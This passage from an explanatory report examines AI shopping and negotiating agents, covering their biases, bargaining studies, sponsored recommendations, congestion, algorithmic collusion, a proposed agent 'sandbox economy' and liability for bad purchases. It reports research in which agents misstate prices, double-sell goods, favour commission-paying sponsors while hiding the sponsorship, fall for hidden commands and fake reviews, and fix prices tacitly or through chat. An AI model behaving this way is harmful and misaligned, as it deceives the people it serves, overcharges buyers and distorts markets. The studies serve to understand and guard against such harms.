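Countries can enact the rest of the Model Law without article 8. Its drafters made the article optional because they thought existing law could deal with unexpected actions and a separate rule might interfere with that law. The article also applies only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise. A shop could exclude it in its terms of service, and a customer's agent might then accept those terms for her. A country that wanted article 8 to protect consumers would have to forbid shops from excluding it.

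## How well agents choose and negotiate for the people they serve

A valid contract can still be a poor bargain. When an agent picks a lamp and agrees on the price, its principal depends on its judgment, which researchers have studied mostly in simulated shops. The best-known experiments date from 2025 and used models that providers have since replaced, so their exact figures are out of date. Newer experiments suggest that several of the weaknesses found in those models remain.

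### Choosing from a page of products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose products. The agent saw eight products of one kind, such as office lamps or staplers, in two rows of four, and had to pick one for a typical person. The researchers ran 500 trials for each of eight categories, shuffling the positions and randomly changing the prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and tags to measure how much each affected the choice.

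From the choices they estimated a score *U* for every product. The chance that an agent chooses product *j* is then

P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ),

where the sum covers all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" tag, with which a shop recommends a product, added 1.06 to the score. That multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^1.06, or about 2.9, so a product with a 10% chance rises to 24%. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table.

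| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Claude's score for a product falls by 1.62 times the logarithm of its price. The tag adds 1.06 to the score, so a seller who has it could charge about 92% more (e^(1.06/1.62) times as much) and sell as often as without it. This figure is an extrapolation, because the researchers tested only modest price changes.

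A product's position on the page also mattered a great deal. Claude chose a product in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, and about five times as often when the same product was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 was biased toward the first column. Neither telling the agents to ignore position nor replacing the page with a plain list of data helped much, so better interfaces for agents won't remove the problem. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's bias switched from the bottom row to the top row. After an update like this, a seller could suddenly lose customers without having changed anything.

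The agents in this shop couldn't open a product page or ask a question, and the imaginary customer had no particular wishes. A real user who asks for a cheap reading lamp gives her agent a reason to look past the top row, and the agents became more sensitive to price when they were told to prioritise it. The experiment also had no human shoppers for comparison. People favour top positions and recommended products too, so the results don't show that agents choose worse than people do.

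### Text that steers an agent

A seller can influence an agent with ordinary advertising copy, without attacking it through hidden commands in a product page. Allouah and colleagues gave a second model the sales figures and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was shopping. In three quarters of the cases the new text made no significant difference, but one mousepad gained 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was shopping. Only one of the eight sellers had this help at a time. If all of them had rewritten their descriptions, some of the gains would probably have cancelled out.

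Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured what such text is worth in money. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product at a price premium of *g*, the sentence is worth

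PE = the smallest *g* for which *S*(*g*) ≤ ½.

One experiment included 113,472 trials with seven language models, using headphones and coffee machines. At equal prices, six of the added texts each won at least 95% of the time, but their values ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the product's price. On $100 headphones, one sentence might let a seller charge $1.60 more and another $21.40 more.

Some of these sentences carry information. If 10,000 customers really bought the headphones, an agent has some reason to prefer them, though it can't tell whether the claim is true. But "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" gives an agent no reason to prefer a product, because the rival product's text said that 1 in 10 buyers returns it, which is the same fact. This pair produced one of the largest premiums. The audit mainly used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the amounts may differ for the agents people use now.

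### Haggling

Buyers and sellers bargain over cars, houses, used goods and business supplies. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. Budgets ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

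As a baseline, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers, play both sides. Weaker models that replaced it on one side paid 1% to 2% more as buyers and received 7% to 14% less as sellers. The sellers' profits must have fallen by a larger share because their costs stayed the same. The average payment in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so expensive property dominates the figures, and a 2% difference came to roughly $30,000.

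Buyers with larger budgets also bargained less. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Some agents told the seller their budget, and the seller then persuaded them to pay more than the retail price. AP2 usually hides the price limit from sellers, but this doesn't help if the agent reveals it.

These were simulated sales with estimated wholesale costs, and the weak models included GPT-3.5, which was already old. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used newer models and real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and bargained with the others for a week without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. One agent bought a snowboard identical to one that the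 employee it represented already owned.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals didn't count. In two of the four markets, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its best at the time. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were 12% or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

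The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A couple of dollars may matter less to people than getting the right book, but someone with a weak agent also never sees the price a better one would have got. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no measurable effect on prices, so the employees couldn't make up for a weak model with tougher instructions.

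The traders in Project Deal were colleagues who had volunteered, and nobody tried to cheat. Customers did test the agent in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. It was good at finding suppliers, but employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire" the agent. The Decoder reports that the shop became profitable in a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, though the agent still made legal mistakes and people could still manipulate it. The agent also had new tools in the second phase, so the improvement wasn't due to better models alone. One office shop is weak evidence about ordinary retail, where few customers test the shopkeeper for fun.

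### Unequal agents and unequal prices

Later work supports the link between a model's ability and the terms it gets. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining over supply contracts, found that more capable models achieved more of the possible gains from a deal and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

If better agents cost more, people with less money will tend to get worse prices. A large company can use the strongest model for every negotiation, while its customers use whatever model their free assistant runs on. Zhu and colleagues found that the model mattered far more for the seller than for the buyer, which suggests that a company gains more by upgrading its agent than a customer does. In Project Deal, though, buyers and sellers gained about equally from better models.

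People differ in how well they haggle, and an average agent may help someone who hates it. Models of a given ability also quickly become cheaper, which helps a buyer facing a human seller or a fixed price. But when the seller's agent improves at the same rate as the buyer's, the gap between them remains.

An agent that negotiates better may also be less honest. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller would have accepted anything above $1.29, but it offered $1.95 as a "fair price" to a buyer that didn't know its costs. Training agents to get better deals made them stronger negotiators but less truthful. When the researchers trained a buyer and a seller together, the result favoured the seller and lowered their combined gains, because aggressive bargaining spoils some deals that would have helped both.

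Even recent agents have clear weaknesses as negotiators. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side cared about. The agents understood this and often made concessions on those points, but they didn't consistently ask for something valuable in return. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers.

### Many agents in one market

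At Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated whole markets, with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. One was for Mexican restaurants and another for building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish, outdoor seating and live music. Her benefit from an order was

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is the value of a suitable meal, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the restaurant offered everything she asked for and 0 if anything was missing. An agent that booked a place without music therefore lost its customer the whole price.

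Agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and rarely chose the third. A business got 10 to 30 times as much trade by answering first. This alone doesn't show that customers lost anything, since taking the first of several equally good offers saves time. But businesses would still have more reason to invest in fast replies than in good food.

Longer lists of search results caused clearer harm. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of results from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

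Some businesses in the simulation invented awards or customer reviews, spread made-up health scares about their rivals, or hid commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored almost all of this. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent their customers' money to the manipulators.

The data were synthetic, and there were no repeat visits. In a real town, a restaurant that wins customers with fake awards gets bad reviews, and a provider whose agent keeps choosing such restaurants has a reason to fix the agent. The experiment is better evidence of how agents may behave in a new market than of how an established market would work.

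Early offers still strongly influence agents in more recent work. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that the first offer in a trading experiment anchored even agents on the opposite side, who could have ignored it. The effect was extreme in the largest GPT model tested.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 agents buying and selling used goods for 30 days. Unlike Microsoft's market, it had ratings and inventories that carried over from earlier trades. In each test, one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then took over 20 of the agents for another week. All five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer without being told to cheat, and they did so more often when they had deadlines.

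When the researchers did tell the 20 agents to exploit other traders, average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly because the agents sold things they didn't have. The share of their agreed sales that involved missing items or exaggerated condition rose from 15% to 33%. The simulated platform recorded a sale as complete once both sides confirmed it, whether or not the goods had arrived. It also didn't reserve an item after a seller accepted an offer, so the seller could sell it again. A real marketplace could stop much of this double selling by reserving the item and holding the money until delivery, but a buyer's agent would still need to check the item's condition.

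### What agents could do better than people

People shopping for a lamp get bored after comparing a few, but an agent can ask a hundred shops about height, light colour and return costs, including details that no shop lists on its website. The Microsoft experiment gives some support for the hope that agents can use such information to choose well. Even with imperfect search, most of the commercial models did better for their customers than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, without any information about seating or music. When the search system returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

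So those agents could already judge a short list of good options but had more trouble finding them. Most also didn't use their supposed advantage, contacting only a few businesses however many they could have asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its customers were no better off. A developer could address part of this with ordinary software that makes the agent collect, say, five offers before choosing.

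Not getting tired has drawbacks too. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, some weak buyer agents kept asking for a discount long after the seller had named its lowest price, until they reached the 30-round limit. But not tiring is useful for tasks that people put off. Agents in Project Deal found buyers for things that had been sitting in closets, and most participants said they would do it again.

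### When sellers pay the provider

An agent may also choose badly because its provider earns more that way. OpenAI has started showing ads in ChatGPT, and Meta plans a fee on sales through Muse. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Google places ads above and below its AI-written search summaries, and in some countries inside them. Meta didn't disclose in its official documents whether businesses could pay for a place in its assistant's answers.

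*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. Instructions that a user wouldn't see suggested favouring certain airlines because they paid the company a commission. The assistant then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

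On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. In a separate test of disclosure, Claude Opus 4.5 left out the sponsorship 98% of the time, even though it had favoured sponsors less than most models. The experiment shows that a company could make an agent favour sponsors with a sentence or two of instructions, and the customer would see only a confident recommendation. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so the experiment isn't evidence that any travel company does this.

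In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How readers met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
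|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, but told to hide its persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Listing the sponsored books first made little difference, so most of the influence came from what the chatbot wrote about them. The experiment can't show that readers were harmed, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were no worse on average. Readers who had used the persuasive chatbot were also about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. A commission on flights is more worrying because the airline that pays the most may also charge the most.

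### Labels for sponsored products

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to write into law. But in the e-book experiment, the warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by less than six percentage points, a statistically insignificant difference. A reader who likes the sound of a novel has little reason to reject it because it is sponsored. A more useful label would show what the user stands to lose, for instance that a similar flight costs $200 less.

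An assistant can also favour a sponsor through the questions it asks. Suppose the sponsor's headphones have a long battery life but pinch the ears. The assistant could ask the user how long she wants the battery to last and never mention comfort. Everything it said afterwards could be true, and a label marking the headphones as sponsored wouldn't reveal the steering. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this kind of steering, though only with simulated shoppers.

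Advertising labels help even less when an agent buys while its user is asleep, because they can then influence only the agent. The agents in the mock shop did choose "Sponsored" products slightly less often, so requiring sellers to label advertising in a form that software can read might protect users from sellers. It wouldn't protect them from a provider that has told its own agent to prefer those sellers.

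### Independent testing

Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards that show how each shopping agent responds to position, price, ratings and tags. They don't want a ranking, because no product is right for everyone. A shopper who cares mostly about price could pick an agent that rarely misses the cheapest item, and a regulator could see whether an update had changed how the agent chooses. Buecheler and colleagues have published their test materials and code for a similar purpose.

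A test result goes out of date whenever the provider changes the model, as the switch in the row Gemini chose most often shows, so testers would have to repeat their work after every update. Sellers can read the dashboards too, so a table showing that one sentence affects a popular agent's choices as much as a 21% difference in price also shows every seller what to write.

Testers also need access to the actual product. Wu and colleagues tested models with instructions they wrote themselves, but a provider's real instructions and commission agreements are private and may differ between users. An outside tester could pose as thousands of different shoppers and check whether the product favours certain brands. To find out whether money caused this, an investigator would need the contracts, which probably means giving a regulator the power to demand them.

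### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers know more than the people they serve and could easily take advantage of them. The law therefore makes them fiduciaries, who must put those people's interests first and may have to pay heavily if they don't. US investment advisers have a similar duty. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues for extending that duty to conversational agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that loyalty requires more than helpfulness, because all the benefits of the agent's work must go to the principal. An assistant that books a suitable flight is helpful, but it isn't loyal if it passed over a cheaper one to earn its provider a commission.

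The duty would have to fall on the provider, since software can't owe one, and someone would have to decide what counts as a breach. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns five duties of human agents into tests: loyalty, obedience, confidentiality, honesty and diligence. An agent fails the loyalty test if it ever commits its principal to terms worse than her limit. One that pays $100 for a $60 lamp therefore passes if the limit was $100, though the benchmark reports the size of the gain separately. A court could similarly check whether an agent stayed within the limit, but it would struggle to establish that a loyal agent would have got the lamp for $60.

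Financial advice also shows how a duty of loyalty can weaken. A US investment adviser may keep many conflicts of interest if the client gives informed consent after full disclosure. An AI agent's provider could put the same disclosure in its terms of service, which would reduce the duty to another notice that few users read.

Large providers would face a further conflict of interest even if sellers paid them nothing. A provider with hundreds of millions of users would often represent both the buyer and the seller, as Claude did in every Project Deal sale. A lawyer normally can't act for both sides of a house sale unless both agree. Both customers would be paying the same company to negotiate against each other. The provider could promise to keep the two agents' information separate, but neither customer could check that it did.

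The strictest version of the duty would ban providers from taking sellers' money, leaving users to pay for their agents. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) explains why providers might resist. A more capable model on a free plan can target ads more precisely, but it also gives people less reason to pay for an ad-free plan. If a ban removed the advertising income, the free plan might get a weaker model or disappear, and the people who rely on it would bargain at a greater disadvantage. In Project Deal, whose participants all worked for an AI company, 46% of those asked said they would pay for an agent like theirs.

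## Market rules when many agents trade

Even an agent that serves its own principal well can make a market worse for everyone else. Most market rules depend on traders getting tired of sending offers, making mistakes independently of one another, acting slowly enough for somebody to step in, and having to talk to one another before they can fix prices. All four assumptions can be false when the traders are AI agents.

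### When asking costs nothing

Few markets limit how many quotes a customer may request or how many jobs a person may apply for, because the effort of asking has always kept the numbers down. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues warn in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents remove this limit. When applicants can use AI to produce tailored cover letters with almost no effort, employers receive so many applications that they struggle to find the right person, even though each applicant is acting sensibly.

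Suppose a town has 100 caterers, and 500 households a month each want a dinner for forty guests. Quotes are spread evenly between $1,000 and $1,600, depending on how busy a caterer is that evening. Each quote takes a caterer 20 minutes to write, which is worth about $10. If a household asks *n* caterers, its cheapest quote will average 1,000 + 600/(*n* + 1) dollars, so one more quote saves it

600 / ((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) dollars.

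The fourth quote saves $30 on average, but a person on the phone may well give up after three. An agent that can ask for free will contact all 100 caterers. The hundredth quote saves the household six cents but costs the caterer $10. If caterers charge $10 per request, the agent stops after seven, because the eighth quote would save only $8.33.

| | By phone | Agents, no fee | Agents, $10 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
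| Requests per household | 3 | 100 | 7 |
| Requests per caterer each month | 15 | 500 | 35 |
| Hours each caterer spends on quotes | 5 | 167 | 12 |

The average caterer still cooks five dinners a month in every column. Without the fee, writing quotes has become a full-time job.

Economists call such a fee Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou, because it makes people pay for the costs they impose on others. Shahidi and colleagues see the same logic in Cloudflare's "pay-per-crawl", which lets a website charge agents for reading its pages, and they expect some social media platforms to charge for each post. Payment methods such as x402 make fees of a few cents practical.

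A refundable deposit works better than a fee when the harm depends on what the sender does next. An agent might reserve tables at ten restaurants and cancel nine. If each restaurant took $20 and returned it when the guests arrived, an honest diner would lose nothing. Deposits also suit complaints, since a fee would deter people with good reason to complain. Someone other than the shop would have to decide which complaints justify returning the deposit.

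Fees are hardest on people with little money. At $10 per application, an unemployed person who applied for fifty jobs would pay $500. *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (2026) examines a free alternative, in which each applicant gets a limited number of signals to send to employers. Employers have no reason to believe a cover letter that says "you are my first choice", because an applicant can write that to all of them, but an applicant with three signals has to choose where to send them. The application system for US medical residencies already uses gold and silver signals in a few specialties. Signals work only if applicants can't get more of them by inventing identities.

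Some congestion may also clear up without new rules. If a caterer's own agent can write a quote for a cent, answering 500 requests a month costs only $5. Fees and signals will matter most where a person still has to do the work, such as interviewing applicants or showing a flat.

### When agents make the same mistake

Hadfield and Koh distinguish two harms from agents that misjudge what people want. If an agent buys a woman the wrong kettle, she is worse off, just as if she had made the mistake herself. If thousands of agents overrate the same kettle, its price also rises, so people who shop for themselves pay more. The price no longer reflects what people want, and the manufacturer takes the strong sales as a reason to make more kettles that few people want.

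Separate mistakes largely cancel out, and a little arithmetic shows how quickly shared ones spoil this. Suppose *n* agents each misjudge the kettle's value, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, the standard deviation of the average error is

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If 10,000 agents each estimate a price and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of $10, the average estimate will be off by about 10 cents. A correlation of only 0.25 between their errors raises that to $5, and adding more agents barely reduces it.

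Hadfield and Koh's conditions for prices to keep working are that buyers are small and that their mistakes are independent. Both look doubtful if a few providers supply most shopping agents. If one provider's agents make a third of all purchases, an update to its model can move prices as a single very large buyer would. Hadfield and Koh add that agents might systematically favour certain marketplaces, or that an outsider might manipulate their choices.

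Shared mistakes don't always leave consumers worse off. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 model by Dai and Koh in which distorted choices push market prices down, sometimes by enough to outweigh the harm from the mistakes. This might happen if agents gave more weight to price than their principals do, since sellers would then have to charge everyone less.

Shared preferences do more damage when supply is fixed. If every company's shipping agent prefers the same haulier, its lorries fill up while other hauliers' lorries stand idle. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) tests a simple remedy for freight markets by putting information about capacity into the agents' instructions. This requires less change to a market than a fee does, but it relies on agents using the information sensibly.

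### When nobody can step in

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. In their joint report on this "flash crash", the two US market regulators traced much of the fall to one large order. A fund company was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price.

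High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold even faster, although few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. Each program followed a reasonable rule, but together the rules created a feedback loop that nobody had planned.

At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices soon began to recover. Five seconds was too short for anyone to assess the situation, so the pause helped by interrupting the loop in which selling by some programs triggered selling by others.

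A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading automatically when prices move too far. US share markets now stop for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, stop again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. Each share also has a price band based on its average price over the last five minutes, and trading in the share stops for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of the band. A market-wide breaker existed in 2010 but did not trigger, because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%.

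Circuit breakers work on exchanges because the operators can see the trades and stop them. Kettles are sold in thousands of shops, so no single operator could pause the trade in them. A shop could stop taking orders once it received fifty times the usual number, but the agents might then rush to the shops still open. The agents' providers are better placed to step in, since each can pause its own agents everywhere at once.

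### High prices without an agreement

Competition law generally bans agreements to fix prices, not high prices themselves. If two petrol stations watch each other's signs and both keep their prices high, they break no law as long as they never agreed to do it. People find this silent coordination hard to sustain, which has made the gap in the law easier to tolerate.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that pricing programs can learn to coordinate without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program kept a running estimate of the profit that each price would eventually bring. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but occasionally tried another. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price.

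Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested language models in the same kind of market. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. If they charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, firm *i* sells

*q*ᵢ = 100 exp(4(2 − *p*ᵢ)) / [exp(4(2 − *p*₁)) + exp(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1]

units per round, where the 1 represents customers who buy from neither firm. The competitive price is $1.47, at which neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge $1.92. The formula gives these profits:

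| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit per round | B's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| $1.65 | $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

When both firms charge $1.92, firm A can earn an extra $7 in one round by cutting its price to $1.65. But if firm B then cuts its own price and both end up at $1.47, each earns $12 less per round than at $1.92. A firm that expects this response has good reason to keep its price at $1.92. Similarly, the programs in the earlier experiment punished a price cut by charging less for a while, then gradually returned to high prices.

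Sceptics doubted that firms would use such programs, because they need long and costly training and competitors can exploit them. Language models need no extra training. Fish and colleagues told each GPT-4 agent to maximise long-run profit over 300 rounds and showed it both firms' past prices. They didn't mention cooperation or reveal that the other firm also used software, and the agents couldn't exchange messages.

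Prices still ended up above the competitive level. Instructions that repeated the importance of profit brought the firms close to monopoly profits. The average price was lower, at $1.69, when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. When the researchers repeated the first version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average was $1.79.

To find out why, they reset earlier runs to a chosen round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set its price about four cents higher on average than it had originally. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. Avoiding a price war is therefore part of the explanation, though four cents is a small fraction of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

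*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that such studies typically use nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets. Fish and colleagues did test one pair of agents with different instructions. Prices stayed above the competitive level, but the agent with the instructions about undercutting earned more. A firm would therefore have a reason to use the more competitive agent, which might eventually bring prices down.

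*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that the results also depend on how a firm sets up its agent. The study used a market for identical goods in which all customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that read the full price history and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Other agents received only a summary and revised their pricing plans every 25 rounds. When these agents faced each other, prices moved toward the competitive level. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions would miss this difference.

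Some evidence also comes from real markets, though it concerns older software. Hadfield and Koh cite a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted an algorithm.

Agents that can send messages may collude openly. *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post, describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels without being told to. One agent wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". Courts would readily recognise an agreement if two sales managers had written that.

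### Why antitrust law struggles

In the United States, a conspiracy to fix prices requires a "meeting of the minds". Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, said in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, that competitors may have such an agreement if they feed private data into the same pricing system and understand that it will influence one another's prices.

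The department applied similar reasoning in a civil case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under the settlement of November 2025, RealPage may use only rental data that is at least a year old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. A Seattle court let a price-fixing case against another software company, Yardi, proceed, but other courts dismissed two cases about hotel pricing software, mainly because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged an agreement among the hotels themselves. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* notes that no court has yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms.

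The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment are a harder case because the firms shared no private data, and each firm only told its agent to make money. Glad argues that intent lies in the human decision to contribute to a system and rely on it, but a shopkeeper who buys an ordinary AI product may not know that it will avoid price wars. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it would lead a seller to collude, it said no.

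No obvious new rule would solve the problem either. A ban on reacting to competitors' prices would also ban ordinary price cuts. If courts instead punished firms for charging too much, they would have to decide the right price for every product. Testing pricing agents in simulated markets before firms use them would probably be more practical. The tests would have to reproduce each firm's actual setup, including what the agent can see and how often it changes its prices.

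Collusion without an agreement may also arise between a platform and its sellers, not only among competing sellers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso on how the two sides can separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of shopping agents. For instance, the platform might put an expensive lamp where agents tend to look, while the seller writes a description they tend to favor. The customer would overpay, even though the two companies had never discussed it.

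### A separate economy for agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose limiting these dangers by partly separating agents' markets from the human economy. They call such a set of markets a "sandbox economy" and classify it by its origin (accidental or deliberate) and its permeability, meaning how strongly it and the human economy affect each other.

| Origin | Permeable | Sealed off |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Agents buy from ordinary shops with ordinary money | Agents trade mostly with one another because dealing with people is impractical |
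| Deliberate | A supervised trial, such as agents running a city's delivery vehicles | A test market with no real money |

"Virtual Agent Economies" predicts that, unless someone intervenes, a large agent economy will develop by accident and be permeable, meaning that money and financial shocks will pass easily between it and the human economy. To make it less permeable, the paper suggests giving agents their own currency and regulating its exchange for ordinary money. If agents then drove the price of computing time up sharply overnight, the losses would be in agent credits, and overseers could restrict conversion into dollars before the trouble spread to the human economy.

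A separate currency could also make the market fairer. Tomašev and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined an auction in which everyone starts with the same amount of money. The result is fair if nobody would swap their purchases and leftover money for somebody else's. For agents, every user might receive 100 credits a month, which their agents could spend on computing time, access to data or an earlier place in a queue. A user with an urgent job could bid 80 credits for computing time tonight, while another user could save her credits for later.

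Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't make the agents equally good at bidding. The auction can also go wrong if winners pay what they bid, because agents then have a reason to bid less than a thing is worth to them, and the one that values it most may lose. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026), which studies auctions where agents compete to do a user's task, calculates that this could destroy up to 37% of the possible value, though the losses in its simulations were often much smaller. Fish and colleagues found that language models can also keep bids down together, just as they keep prices up.

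Tomašev and colleagues propose three layers of oversight, because people can't follow thousands of trades a second. AI overseers would watch the market, enforce simple rules and flag suspicious behaviour. Another automated system would freeze the accounts or transactions involved and collect the evidence. Human experts would handle only the most complex, unusual or serious cases, using records that nobody can secretly change.

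AI overseers would work like a circuit breaker that can stop one agent without closing the whole market. But if they ran on the same model as the agents they watched, they could make the same errors. For example, a false product description that fooled the agents might also fool the overseers. It would be safer to use a different model for oversight and to enforce limits on speed and spending with ordinary software.

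A bigger objection is that separation works only by making the agent economy less useful. Tomašev and colleagues concede that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", since agents must deal with people and ordinary businesses, and that a permeable one always carries some risk of spreading a crisis. No single company or government can choose the degree of separation, because it depends on what everyone else does. Agents already pay ordinary shops with cards and stablecoins, and their users would have little reason to accept a currency that buys less.

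If people could convert only $1 million worth of agent credits into dollars each day, a crash among agents could drain no more than $1 million a day from the human economy. But a firm whose agents had honestly earned $5 million would have to wait at least five days for its money, and longer if other firms were waiting too. The limit would matter less in a small trial, such as one where agents share out a university campus's electricity, because few credits would need to be converted into dollars.

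## Who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing

In Wagman's example of the $5,000 holiday, the user authorized the spending and the sellers delivered what the agent ordered, but the flights were on the wrong weekend. No existing rule determines who bears the loss. According to Wagman, it could fall on the user, the agent's provider, the airline whose agent removed the checked bags, the platform that ranked the hotels, or the company that processed the payment.

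The law is clearer about some other bad purchases. A thief might break into the user's AI account and have the agent book him a flight. Hidden text on a hotel's website might make the agent book the most expensive suite, or the agent might spend $6,000 despite the $5,000 limit. Who bears the loss depends on what went wrong and which card the agent used.

### Debit cards

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. It treats a payment as unauthorized if a person other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The theft fits this description, so the bank bears most of the loss.

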